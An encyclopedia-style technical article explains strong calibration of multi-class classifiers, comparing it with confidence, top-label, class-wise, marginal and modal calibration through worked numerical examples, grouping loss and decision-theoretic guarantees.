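# Strong calibration of multi-class classifiers

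## Predicted probabilities and what it means to calibrate them

A classifier is a statistical model or program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers output a probability for every class instead of a single answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the classes occur. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30 percent of them. For two outcomes, such as rain or no rain, this is almost a full definition. For three or more, people use "calibration" for several conditions that are not equivalent. Strong calibration is the most demanding of those that involve only the predictions and the outcomes.

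*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes. An autonomous vehicle's camera takes an image containing at most one living thing, and the classifier divides probability among "no creature", "person" and "animal". For one image the output might be (0.9, 0.1, 0), in that order.

A classifier's predicted probabilities form a vector of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three classes, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the uniform forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at its center. For k classes, the simplex has k − 1 dimensions because the last probability follows from the others.

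X is an input drawn at random from some population, and Y is its true class, or label. The classifier g predicts the vector g(X), whose entry for class y is g_y(X). The label can also be written as a vector e_Y, called the one-hot label, with a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. An image of a person, for example, has the label (0, 1, 0). One-hot labels are the corners of the simplex, so a single image can hardly ever show whether a forecast of (0.9, 0.1, 0) was good. Only the proportions in a large group of images can be compared with 0.9 and 0.1.

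Conditional probability makes "in a group" precise. P(Y = y | B) is the probability of class y among the cases in which B holds. Every definition of calibration requires a conditional probability to equal a predicted one, and the definitions differ in which condition B they use.

### Two classes

In the two-class case there is little to choose. Call the classes 1 and 2. The classifier is calibrated if

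P(Y = 1 | g_1(X) = s) = s

for every value s that it outputs. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reprint a table from 1920 that checks 123 weather forecasts in just this way. On 15 occasions the forecast chance of rain lay between 40 and 49 percent, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53 percent. Those forecasts were somewhat too low, as far as 15 cases can tell.

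Calibration lets a user act on the predicted probabilities directly. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case and the probabilities are calibrated, the user minimizes the average loss by acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, the best threshold is different, and the user has to search for it, and repeat the search whenever the relative losses change.

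### Three or more classes: what to condition on

Suppose the vehicle's classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for a thousand images and (0.9, 0, 0.1) for another thousand, but mixes up people and animals. Each set contains 900 empty scenes, and the remaining 100 images show animals in the first set and people in the second.

Confidence calibration conditions only on the highest predicted probability. Here that probability is 0.9 for all two thousand images, and the class it belongs to, "no creature", is correct for 1,800 of them, so the classifier meets the condition. Guo and colleagues used confidence calibration in 2017 when they reported that modern neural networks are miscalibrated, and much of the later work in machine learning adopted it. However, it does not test whether the separate probabilities for a pedestrian and a deer are accurate, which matters because a driver would brake differently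 for each.

Class-wise calibration conditions on the predicted probability of one class at a time. If a classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.1 on a thousand images and none of them shows a person, it is not class-wise calibrated. Class-wise calibration can still miss errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a three-class classifier that satisfies both confidence calibration and class-wise calibration, although all six probability vectors it outputs are wrong.

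The remaining option is to condition on the whole vector, that is, to group only those inputs that receive exactly the same prediction. A classifier is strongly calibrated if

P(Y = y | g(X)) = g_y(X) for every class y,

with exceptions only on a set of inputs of probability zero. In the example, 90 percent of the images that receive (0.9, 0.1, 0) must be empty, 10 percent must show a person and none may show an animal, and the corresponding statement must hold for every other vector that the classifier outputs. The true label proportions among inputs that receive a vector v are the value r(v) of the calibration function, so the condition is simply r(v) = v.

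A medical example shows why one might want strong calibration. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, consider a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4 using tissue images. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same highest probability, for the same grade. But the probability of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 under the first and 0.4 under the second, and a doctor deciding on aggressive treatment needs that sum to be right. Strong calibration ensures that it is, whereas confidence calibration does not, because if all four probabilities are right then so is the sum of any two.

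With two classes, the vector is (s, 1 − s), which has only one free number, so strong and class-wise calibration are equivalent. Confidence calibration is still strictly weaker, as Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) make clear in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both state that it is equivalent to the other two. It is weaker because it pools the two classes. Suppose 100 inputs receive the prediction (0.7, 0.3) and 80 of them belong to class 1, while another 100 receive (0.3, 0.7) and 60 of them belong to class 2. The favoured class is correct in 140 of the 200 cases, which is exactly the predicted 70 percent, but neither prediction matches the class frequencies in its own group.

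### Calibration is not accuracy

The two thousand images contain 1,800 empty scenes, 100 people and 100 animals. Suppose a forecaster ignores the camera and outputs these base rates, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), for every image. Because every image gets the same prediction, there is only one group to check, and its proportions match the prediction exactly. The forecaster is therefore strongly calibrated, but it is useless to the vehicle because it can't distinguish one image from another.

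Dawid observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated, and DeGroot and Fienberg called such a forecaster useless in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). A classifier can also be very accurate but miscalibrated, for example if it always gives its favoured class probability 1 and is correct 99 times in 100.

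Many different classifiers can be strongly calibrated for the same problem. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, for any function h of the input X, predicting the true class proportions given h(X) yields a strongly calibrated classifier. If h is constant, the result is the base-rate forecast. If h preserves everything about the input, the result is the true conditional distribution of the label given X, which no classifier can improve on. Other functions keep only some of the information, such as whether the camera took the image at night. Strong calibration therefore does not measure how much information a classifier extracts from its input.

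To reward both properties at once, forecasters use proper scores: losses for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The oldest and best known is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted vector and the one-hot label. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three parts, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to any number of categories and to every score for which the truth is the only best report:

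expected score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast and does not depend on the classifier. Resolution measures how far the true proportions in the different prediction groups lie from the base rates, and a larger value improves (lowers) the score. Reliability is the average divergence between the prediction and the true proportions r(g(X)), so despite the name, a larger value means less reliable predictions. It is zero exactly when the classifier is strongly calibrated.

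The vehicle example gives the following Brier scores for the base-rate forecaster, the classifier that swaps people and animals, and a corrected classifier that outputs the same two vectors for the right images.

| Classifier | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates for every image | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Corrected | 0.185 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.180 |
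| People and animals swapped | 0.185 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.200 |

The swapped classifier separates people from animals exactly as well as the corrected one, and anyone who knew about the mistake could undo it. Without that correction, however, its predicted probabilities are worse than the base rates. Accuracy would not have revealed any of this, because the swapped classifier, the corrected classifier and the base rates all give "no creature" the highest probability for every image and are right nine times in ten.

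### Origins and names

The condition is much older than the name "strong calibration". It comes from weather forecasting, where it was usually called reliability, and it at first concerned single events. For example, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and one compares each probability with how often it rained on the days given that forecast.

DeGroot and Fienberg had defined calibration for whole probability vectors by 1983. Their forecaster gives a probability for each of several outcomes, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature in intervals of 5 °C, and is well calibrated if, over all the times they give a particular vector, the outcomes occur with the frequencies in that vector. They pointed out that a forecaster who is calibrated for "rain" against "no rain" may no longer be calibrated once "rain" is divided into several kinds, and described the full condition as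 "a demanding requirement". Bröcker stated the same condition for K categories and called forecasts that meet it reliable. In econometrics, *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) stated it for forecasts of any numerical quantity and called it auto-calibration, because it conditions on the forecast itself.

Machine learning researchers took up calibration of the entire probability vector in 2019. Vaicenavicius and colleagues objected that the common evaluation methods considered only the score of the predicted class, and set out a framework for evaluating the whole vector. They used the terms "calibrated" and "reliable" without a qualifier. Widmann and colleagues called this property "calibration in the strong sense", or strong calibration, to distinguish it from confidence calibration.

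That name is still used, for example in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025), but it has not replaced the others. Silva Filho and colleagues use the term multiclass calibration. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting predicted probabilities, uses full calibration, and *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) uses canonical calibration. Distribution calibration is another synonym. Resin and colleagues use auto-calibration and complain, with some justice, of a "perplexing variety of names".

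The names of the weaker conditions are more confusing, because one term can have two meanings. Resin and colleagues document that some authors use "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration, while others use it for the stricter version that must hold separately for each predicted class. "Marginal calibration" can be another name for class-wise calibration, or it can mean only that the average predicted probability of each class equals its overall frequency. Readers can best tell which meaning is intended by checking what the formula conditions on.

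### A different "strong calibration" in medicine

Clinical statistics uses the term "strong calibration" for a different condition. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration for models that predict a patient's risk of an event in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016). Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too close to the average risk. Moderate calibration is the ordinary two-class condition, under which one in four patients with a predicted risk of 25 percent has the event. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every covariate pattern, or combination of predictor values.

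In the notation above, the clinical condition is P(Y = y | X) = g_y(X), which conditions on the input instead of the prediction. It implies strong calibration in the machine-learning sense, but the converse is false. For example, a forecaster that always predicts the base rates is strongly calibrated in the machine-learning sense, but it fails the clinical condition unless X carries no information about Y. Tsyplakov drew the same distinction, calling a forecast "ideal" if it is calibrated with respect to all the available information. An auto-calibrated forecast need not be ideal.

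Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration, as they define it, utopian. In their simulations, four predictors with three values each give 81 covariate patterns, so in a validation set of 100 patients many patterns contain a single patient and have an observed event rate of either 0 or 1. Even with 10,000 patients for developing the model and another 10,000 for validating it, predicted risks did not match observed event rates for every pattern. Agreement was close to perfect only with ten million patients for development and ten million for validation. They advise modellers to aim for moderate calibration, which they prove is enough to ensure that decisions based on the model do no worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. For a binary outcome, strong calibration in the machine-learning sense is the same as their moderate calibration, so they do not consider it utopian.

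## What the condition requires of the whole vector

For any predicted vector v, the calibration function r gives the true label proportions among the inputs that receive v:

r(v) = (P(Y = 1 | g(X) = v), …, P(Y = k | g(X) = v)).

The vector r(v) is a point in the probability simplex. It is also the average of the one-hot label e_Y over the inputs for which the classifier g outputs v, so r(g(X)) = E[e_Y | g(X)]. Strong calibration requires r(v) = v for every vector v that the classifier outputs. r has no definite value at vectors the classifier never outputs, so the condition does not apply to them.

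### Tabulating the labels

Suppose the vehicle's classifier outputs only three different vectors, whose entries are again in the order "no creature", "person", "animal". To find r, an engineer sorts 1,000 labelled images into groups with identical output and calculates the proportion of each label in each group. For simplicity, we treat these proportions as exact.

| Prediction v | Images | No creature | Person | Animal | r(v) | r(v) − v |
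|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 300 | 60 | 120 | 120 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0, −0.1, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 200 | 20 | 20 | 160 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) |

The classifier is not strongly calibrated, because in the middle row the probability of a person is too high and that of an animal too low. All the numbers in a row have to match for the same group of images, so an opposite error in another row would not offset this one. Since r(v) and v both sum to 1, the entries of r(v) − v sum to zero, which leaves k − 1 independent comparisons for each vector when there are k classes.

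Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum observe in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that strong calibration depends only on the joint distribution of the predictions g(X) and the labels Y. Someone with a long enough list of pairs (g(X), Y) could therefore check it without seeing the inputs X.

A neural network rarely outputs exactly the same vector twice, so each of its groups would contain one image. The definition still makes sense in that case. The calibration function is then the function of the prediction that satisfies

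E[1{g(X) ∈ B} (e_Y − r(g(X)))] = 0 for every region B of the simplex,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In words, averaging r over the predictions in any region gives the label frequencies in that region. This determines r up to sets of probability zero, but nobody can read r off a finite table any more.

If the whole vector is right, anything a user calculates from it is also right, not only sums of its entries. For example, the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) implies that three quarters of the creatures in those images are people, which is correct (150 of 200). Vaicenavicius and colleagues state the general principle that a calibrated classifier induces a calibrated classifier for every problem derived from the original one, for instance by merging classes or asking only whether the favoured class is correct.

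### Constructing calibrated classifiers

A classifier that predicts the true class proportions given some function h of the input is always strongly calibrated. The function h sorts inputs into bins, and every input in a bin receives that bin's label proportions as its prediction. If no two bins have the same proportions, each group of inputs with identical predictions is a single bin, so the prediction matches the group's label proportions. If several bins share the proportions v, they merge into one group, whose label proportions are also v because they are an average of the bins' proportions.

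The formal proof uses the tower property of conditional expectations: averaging within fine groups and then averaging the results over coarser groups gives the same answer as averaging over the coarser groups directly. Since g(X) = E[e_Y | h(X)] is a function of h(X), grouping by g(X) is at least as coarse as grouping by h(X), and so

r(g(X)) = E[e_Y | g(X)] = E[E[e_Y | h(X)] | g(X)] = E[g(X) | g(X)] = g(X).

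Conversely, every strongly calibrated classifier g satisfies g(X) = P(Y | g(X)), which is the construction with h = g. The construction therefore produces exactly the strongly calibrated classifiers. Resin and colleagues make the same point in terms of information, saying that the auto-calibrated forecasts are exactly those that are ideal for someone who knows only the forecast.

Choosing h = g also works when g is miscalibrated. This gives the classifier r(g(X)), which replaces each prediction v with r(v). In the table, this would change only the middle prediction, to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). So every classifier has a strongly calibrated version, but finding it requires knowing r.

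A small example shows how different the resulting classifiers can be. Suppose the camera photographs four equally common kinds of scene, and nothing in an image besides the kind of scene helps predict the label. The true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3, 0) in the city by day, (0.9, 0.1, 0) in the city by night, (0.9, 0, 0.1) in the forest by day and (0.7, 0, 0.3) in the forest by night.

| What h retains | Predictions | Grouping loss |
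|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for every image | 0.040 |
| Day or night | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) by day, (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) by night | 0.035 |
| City or forest | (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the city, (0.8, 0, 0.2) in the forest | 0.020 |
| Both | The four true vectors | 0 |

All four classifiers are strongly calibrated. The two in the middle rows retain different information, one the time of day and the other the place, and knowing one of these doesn't reveal the other.

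### What a shared prediction can hide

The day-or-night classifier gives every daytime image a 15 percent chance of showing a person. The true chance is 30 percent in the city and zero in the forest. The two errors cancel across daytime images, so comparing predictions with label frequencies cannot reveal them.

Grouping loss, the last column of the table, measures what such cancellation hides. Write q(X) for the true conditional distribution of the label given the input. For the Brier score,

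grouping loss = E‖q(X) − r(g(X))‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same prediction, averaged over all predictions. It involves r(g(X)) instead of g(X), so it is separate from calibration error, and the two add up with the irreducible randomness of the labels to give the expected score. In the four-scene example the irreducible part is 0.30, and the base-rate forecast scores 0.34.

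*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) takes the term "grouping loss" from Kull and Flach and shows that this loss is a kind of variance for other proper scores as well. For the logarithmic score, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between q(X) and r(g(X)). *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated two-class tasks for which q(X) can be calculated exactly. It points out that if a forecaster reports the base rate for every input, this average divergence equals the mutual information between the input and the label, which is all the information the input carries about the label.

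A cancer-risk classifier might assign a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60 percent of whom have cancer. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that this group could combine patients who all have cancer with others of whom only 20 percent do. Good accuracy does not rule this out. They construct a two-class classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet its scores, always 0.2 or 0.7, differ from the true probability for every input. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold a score falls, so the true probabilities on that side can vary widely without affecting it.

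Measuring grouping loss is difficult because q(X) is unknown and most datasets have one label per input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They group inputs with similar scores, split each group into regions according to the network's internal features, and compare the regions' label frequencies. If a group with score 0.7 splits into equal halves with frequencies 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is at least 0.01. This is only a lower bound because it misses differences within regions. To avoid overestimating the loss, they correct for chance differences between small regions and for the variation created by grouping slightly different scores.

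They applied the estimator to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. Recalibration did not remove it. One network was calibrated after the correction but was still strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in the other. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the problem arises mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

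These measurements concern only the highest predicted probability, because there were too few images per class for a finer analysis. They do not establish how much variation remains among images with the same full vector. Two images with the same top probability can differ in their other entries, and those entries may explain part of the variation that the study found. For the event that the favoured class is correct, grouping by the full vector instead of the top probability can reduce the average variance within groups but not increase it.

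Newer work on language models has the same limitation, since it usually examines a single confidence score for each answer. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, developed more sample-efficient estimators and found substantial grouping loss in question answering, but less in larger models. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) used the models' internal representations of the inputs to locate regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that aggregate checks had missed.

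*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model reports confidence 0.8 for every answer, and 80 percent of its answers are correct, but the other 20 percent all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, and the mistakes are perfectly predictable. If the model had reported 0.9 throughout, correcting this to 0.8 would lower the squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 would all be grouping loss.

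Dey and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. They trained a predictor of correctness that could use the model's hidden states, then approximated it as closely as possible with an order-preserving function of the original confidence score. The predictor's Brier score was 0.012 to 0.017 lower than the approximation's. Part of that gap may come from the requirement to preserve order rather than from grouping loss.

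### What a user can rely on

Strong calibration says little about a single image, but it gives a strong guarantee to anyone who makes decisions from the predicted vector. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from taking action a when the true class is y, and let δ be a decision rule that assigns an action δ(v) to every vector v. Before learning the label, the user can calculate an expected payoff from the prediction. If the classifier is strongly calibrated, this calculation is correct:

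E[u(δ(g(X)), Y) | g(X)] = Σ_y g_y(X) u(δ(g(X)), y).

All inputs with prediction v lead to the same action δ(v), so within that group the payoff depends only on the label. The labels in the group have distribution r(v) = v, so the expected payoff computed from v is correct for the group. Averaging over all predictions shows that the user's overall expected payoff is also correct.

The argument holds even if the rule is a poor one or the payoffs are not known in advance. A developer can therefore supply the same predictions to many users with different aims, and each can compare rules without trying them out. A user who always takes the action with the highest calculated payoff does at least as well, on average, as they would with any other rule based on the vector.

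The classifier with three outputs shows what goes wrong without strong calibration. Suppose gentle braking has a loss of 1 if the road is empty, 20 if there is a person and 5 if there is an animal, while hard braking has losses of 10, 2 and 12. For the prediction (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the calculated average loss is 11.7 for gentle braking and 6.6 for hard braking, so the vehicle brakes hard. But the true proportions are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so the actual average loss is 7.6. For the other two predictions, gentle braking has the lower loss and the calculation is right. Over all 1,000 images, the vehicle's designers would expect an average loss of 6.75, but the actual average would be 7.05.

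In general, the error for a prediction v is Σ_y (r_y(v) − v_y) u(δ(v), y). Its absolute value is at most the total variation distance between r(v) and v (half the sum of the absolute differences) times the gap between the best and worst payoffs of the chosen action. In the braking example, the distance is 0.1 and the losses from hard braking range from 2 to 12, so the bound is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The actual error, 7.6 − 6.6 = 1.0, equals the bound.

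The guarantee covers only decision rules that use the forecast vector alone, though they may also randomize. Suppose a vehicle in the four-scene example receives the base-rate forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but also consults a map and brakes only in the city. The chance of a person there is 20 percent, twice the forecast probability, so the payoff of braking calculated from the forecast is wrong. For the guarantee to cover this vehicle, calibration would have to hold separately in the city and in the forest, which means conditioning on location as well as the forecast.

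A user who relies on the vector alone may still do much worse than one who knows the true probabilities. Suppose that, among cancer patients with a predicted risk of 0.6, half have a true risk of 1 and half have a true risk of 0.2. Let the loss be 0.6 for treating a healthy patient and 0.4 for leaving a sick one untreated, so that the doctor should treat above a risk of 0.6. At exactly 0.6, treating everybody and treating nobody both give an average loss of 0.24. Treating only the half with a risk of 1 would reduce it to 0.04. The calibrated prediction correctly gives the loss of 0.24, but it does not show that a better decision exists.

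*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) bounds this loss for two-class decisions. If the costs of the two errors sum to 1 and the calibrated probability is exactly at the decision threshold, the avoidable loss is at least the grouping loss within the group and at most half the square root of that grouping loss. In the cancer example, the grouping loss, counting one class only, is 0.16, so the bounds are 0.16 and 0.20. The avoidable loss is 0.20, the upper bound. Grouping loss does less harm when the calibrated probability is far from the threshold, because the hidden variation is then less likely to change the best decision.

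The guarantee also works in reverse: if the calculated payoff is right for every payoff table and every rule, the classifier must be strongly calibrated. Consider a user who can bet on class y or abstain. The bet pays 1 if the label is y and 0 otherwise, abstaining pays 0, and the user bets whenever the prediction lies in a region B. The calculated payoff is correct only if

E[1{g(X) ∈ B} (1{Y = y} − g_y(X))] = 0.

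If this holds for all classes and all regions, then g(X) satisfies the equation that defines r(g(X)), so g(X) = r(g(X)) with probability 1.

### Two ways to measure the error

Real classifiers are almost never perfectly calibrated, so researchers want to know by how much they fail. The most direct measure is the average distance between the prediction and the true proportions,

E[d(r(g(X)), g(X))],

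for some distance d on the simplex. Common choices are the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), the total variation distance, which is half of that, and the squared Euclidean distance. For the classifier with three outputs, only the middle group contributes, with 30 percent of the images and a residual of (0, −0.1, 0.1). The L1 error is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, the total variation error is 0.03 and the squared Euclidean error is 0.006. The squared version is the reliability term of the Brier score.

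If d is zero only for identical vectors, the average is zero exactly when the classifier is strongly calibrated. This average is often called the expected calibration error (ECE), though in machine learning that name usually refers to the version for the highest probability alone. Because it is an average, a large error on a rare prediction has little effect on it. For applications where such errors matter, Vaicenavicius and colleagues also define the largest distance over all predictions, which is 0.2 here under the L1 distance, and averages restricted to one part of the simplex.

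The other measure looks for a systematic pattern in the residual e_Y − g(X). A test function w assigns to each predicted vector a list of k weights, and the calibration error with respect to a family W of test functions is the largest value, over all w in W, of

E[w(g(X)) · (e_Y − g(X))],

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Every user with a payoff table and a decision rule has such a function: the weight for class y is w_y(v) = u(δ(v), y), the payoff if y turns out to be the label. The expectation is then the amount by which the user's actual average payoff exceeds the calculated one.

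Since w(g(X)) is the same for all inputs with the same prediction, averaging within each group turns e_Y into r(g(X)):

E[w(g(X)) · (e_Y − g(X))] = E[w(g(X)) · (r(g(X)) − g(X))].

A strongly calibrated classifier therefore has zero error for every family W. For a miscalibrated one, the error depends on how large the weights may be. The weights need some bound because doubling w doubles the expectation. Widmann and colleagues show that if W contains all continuous functions, the error can therefore only be zero or infinite.

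Suppose W contains all functions whose weights lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed prediction v, no choice of weights can make w(v) · (r(v) − v) larger than the sum of the absolute values |r_y(v) − v_y|. The following weights reach that maximum: 1 for each class that occurs more often than predicted, and −1 for each class that occurs less often. This choice depends only on v, so it is a legitimate test function, and the largest expectation is exactly

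E‖r(g(X)) − g(X)‖₁,

the average L1 distance. In the example, a weight of −1 on "person" and 1 on "animal" for the middle prediction gives 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.06, as before.

If the weights must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is the average total variation distance instead. The entries of r(v) − v sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the L1 distance, and the best choice gives those weight 1 and the rest weight 0. The average total variation distance is therefore the most by which any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can misjudge their average payoff. This makes total variation an exception to Widmann and colleagues' criticism that calibration errors in general have no meaningful unit or scale, though the criticism is fair for many other distances.

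The two measures agree in these cases, but they require different calculations. The average distance contains r, which is unknown. For a single fixed w, one can estimate E[w(g(X)) · (e_Y − g(X))] by averaging over the data, even if no prediction occurs twice. But searching a finite sample for the best of all bounded functions leads to overfitting if every prediction is unique, because w can then fit each label separately. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with predictions close to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the search would give an L1 error of about 0.36 instead of 0.

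Smaller families avoid some of this overfitting but impose a weaker condition. Gopalan and colleagues show that the familiar kinds of calibration correspond to particular restrictions on w. The table applies these restrictions to the classifier that swaps people and animals, which outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) equally often. All weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Test functions allowed | Zero error means | Error of the swapped classifier |
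|---|---|---|
| The same weights for every prediction | Average predictions equal the class frequencies | 0 |
| Weight on the favoured class only, depending on its probability | Confidence calibration | 0 |
| The same, but depending also on which class is favoured | Top-label calibration | 0 |
| Weight on one class only, depending on that class's probability | Class-wise calibration | 0.1 |
| All bounded functions | Strong calibration | 0.2 |

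A restricted family can still detect every error. Widmann and colleagues define families using kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two predictions, and some of these families give zero only under strong calibration. Other restrictions keep only the tests that matter to certain users. Decision calibration, which Gopalan and colleagues trace to work by Zhao and colleagues, does this for people choosing from a fixed set of actions.

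## Why checking single probabilities is not enough

Most calibration checks in common use test one probability at a time, either the highest or that of a particular class. They need much less data than a check of the whole probability vector because they sort the inputs into fewer, larger groups. But errors in opposite directions can cancel within a large group, so a classifier can pass all of these checks even if every vector it outputs is wrong.

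### Five weaker conditions

Let A be the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability for the input X, and let M be that probability. For the prediction (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the favoured class A is class 2 and M is 0.5. If several classes tie for the highest probability, assume for now that a fixed rule picks one of them. Five conditions are weaker than strong calibration:

- Confidence calibration: P(Y = A | M) = M.
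- Top-label calibration: P(Y = A | A, M) = M.
- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = y | g_y(X)) = g_y(X) for every class y.
- Marginal calibration: P(Y = y) = E[g_y(X)] for every class y.
- Modal calibration: among inputs with the same favoured class, that class is also the most frequent label.

Resin and colleagues introduced modal calibration in 2026. It requires only that the classifier favour the right class, on average, within each group. Unlike the other four conditions, it does not compare any predicted probability with a frequency.

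Confidence calibration and top-label calibration differ only in whether the condition includes the favoured class. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that it should, because users always learn the class together with its probability. Suppose a model tells a patient that they have disease D with probability 0.6. Confidence calibration implies that, among all patients given a probability of 0.6 for their predicted disease, whichever it is, 60 percent have that disease. The patient wants to know about the people who received 0.6 for disease D. In an example from the paper, half of the patients receive 0.6 for one disease and 20 percent of them have it, while the other half receive 0.6 for another disease and all of them have it. The pooled frequency is exactly 60 percent, but the predicted probability is off by 0.4 for each disease.

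Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this in a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For test images with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was nearly the same, but the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one particular class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Some of this spread may be chance, since only roughly 800 of the 10,000 test images had a top probability below 0.9, and these were divided among all the lower ranges and all ten classes. The result for the highest range is firmer because it contains nearly 92 percent of the images. Confidence and accuracy differed there by about 0.01 overall, but by about 0.05 when the network predicted a class that accounted for roughly 8 percent of the test images.

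### Which conditions imply which

Strong calibration implies all five conditions. Four of them compare probabilities with frequencies after merging groups of inputs with identical predictions into larger groups. If the proportions are right in every small group, their average is right in the merged group. Modal calibration, the fifth condition, also follows because if class 1 has the highest probability in every vector of a group, it has the highest probability in their average, which under strong calibration is the group's label distribution.

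Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration, because averaging over the favoured classes removes A from the condition. Similarly, class-wise calibration implies marginal calibration, because one can average over all values of g_y(X). Resin and colleagues show that there are no other implications, so the complete order is

strong ⇒ top-label ⇒ confidence,

strong ⇒ class-wise ⇒ marginal,

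strong ⇒ modal.

Four small examples show that no other implications hold between the five weaker conditions. If an example has several predictions, they occur equally often.

| Predictions | True proportions | Top-label | Confidence | Class-wise | Marginal | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4); (0.4, 0.3, 0.3); (0.4, 0.6, 0); (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4); (0.3, 0.4, 0.3); (0.5, 0.5, 0); (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
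| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3); (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1); (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Resin and colleagues describe a classifier that always outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its top probability is correct, so it satisfies top-label calibration, which checks only that probability. But the other two probabilities are so wrong that class 2 is the most common label, even though class 1 has the highest predicted probability.

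The classifier with four predictions, from Silva Filho and colleagues, shows that class-wise calibration does not imply confidence calibration, even though the highest probability is always the probability of some class. Class 1 receives probability 0.4 in two predictions, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). Its true proportions there are 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4, as class-wise calibration requires. But 0.4 is the highest probability only in the first vector, so confidence calibration leaves out the second, which would offset the error. It instead pools the first vector with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The favoured class is correct 30 percent of the time for the first and 40 percent for the other, so the average is 35 percent instead of the required 40.

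A classifier that always outputs (1, 0) when 20 percent of the labels belong to class 2 is extremely overconfident, yet it satisfies modal calibration. It would still do so if only 51 percent of the labels belonged to class 1.

The last row matters in practice because Resin and colleagues suggest checking confidence, marginal and modal calibration together as a compromise between effort and strength. This requires one reliability diagram (a plot of observed frequencies against predicted probabilities), a comparison of k averages, and a table of favoured classes against true labels. Class-wise calibration and top-label calibration each require at least k reliability diagrams. The two-prediction classifier that Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed passes all three checks, although both of its predictions are off by 0.2 in total variation distance. The combination would catch many faulty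 classifiers, but passing it is weak evidence that the full probability vectors are right.

### Six wrong predictions that pass all five checks

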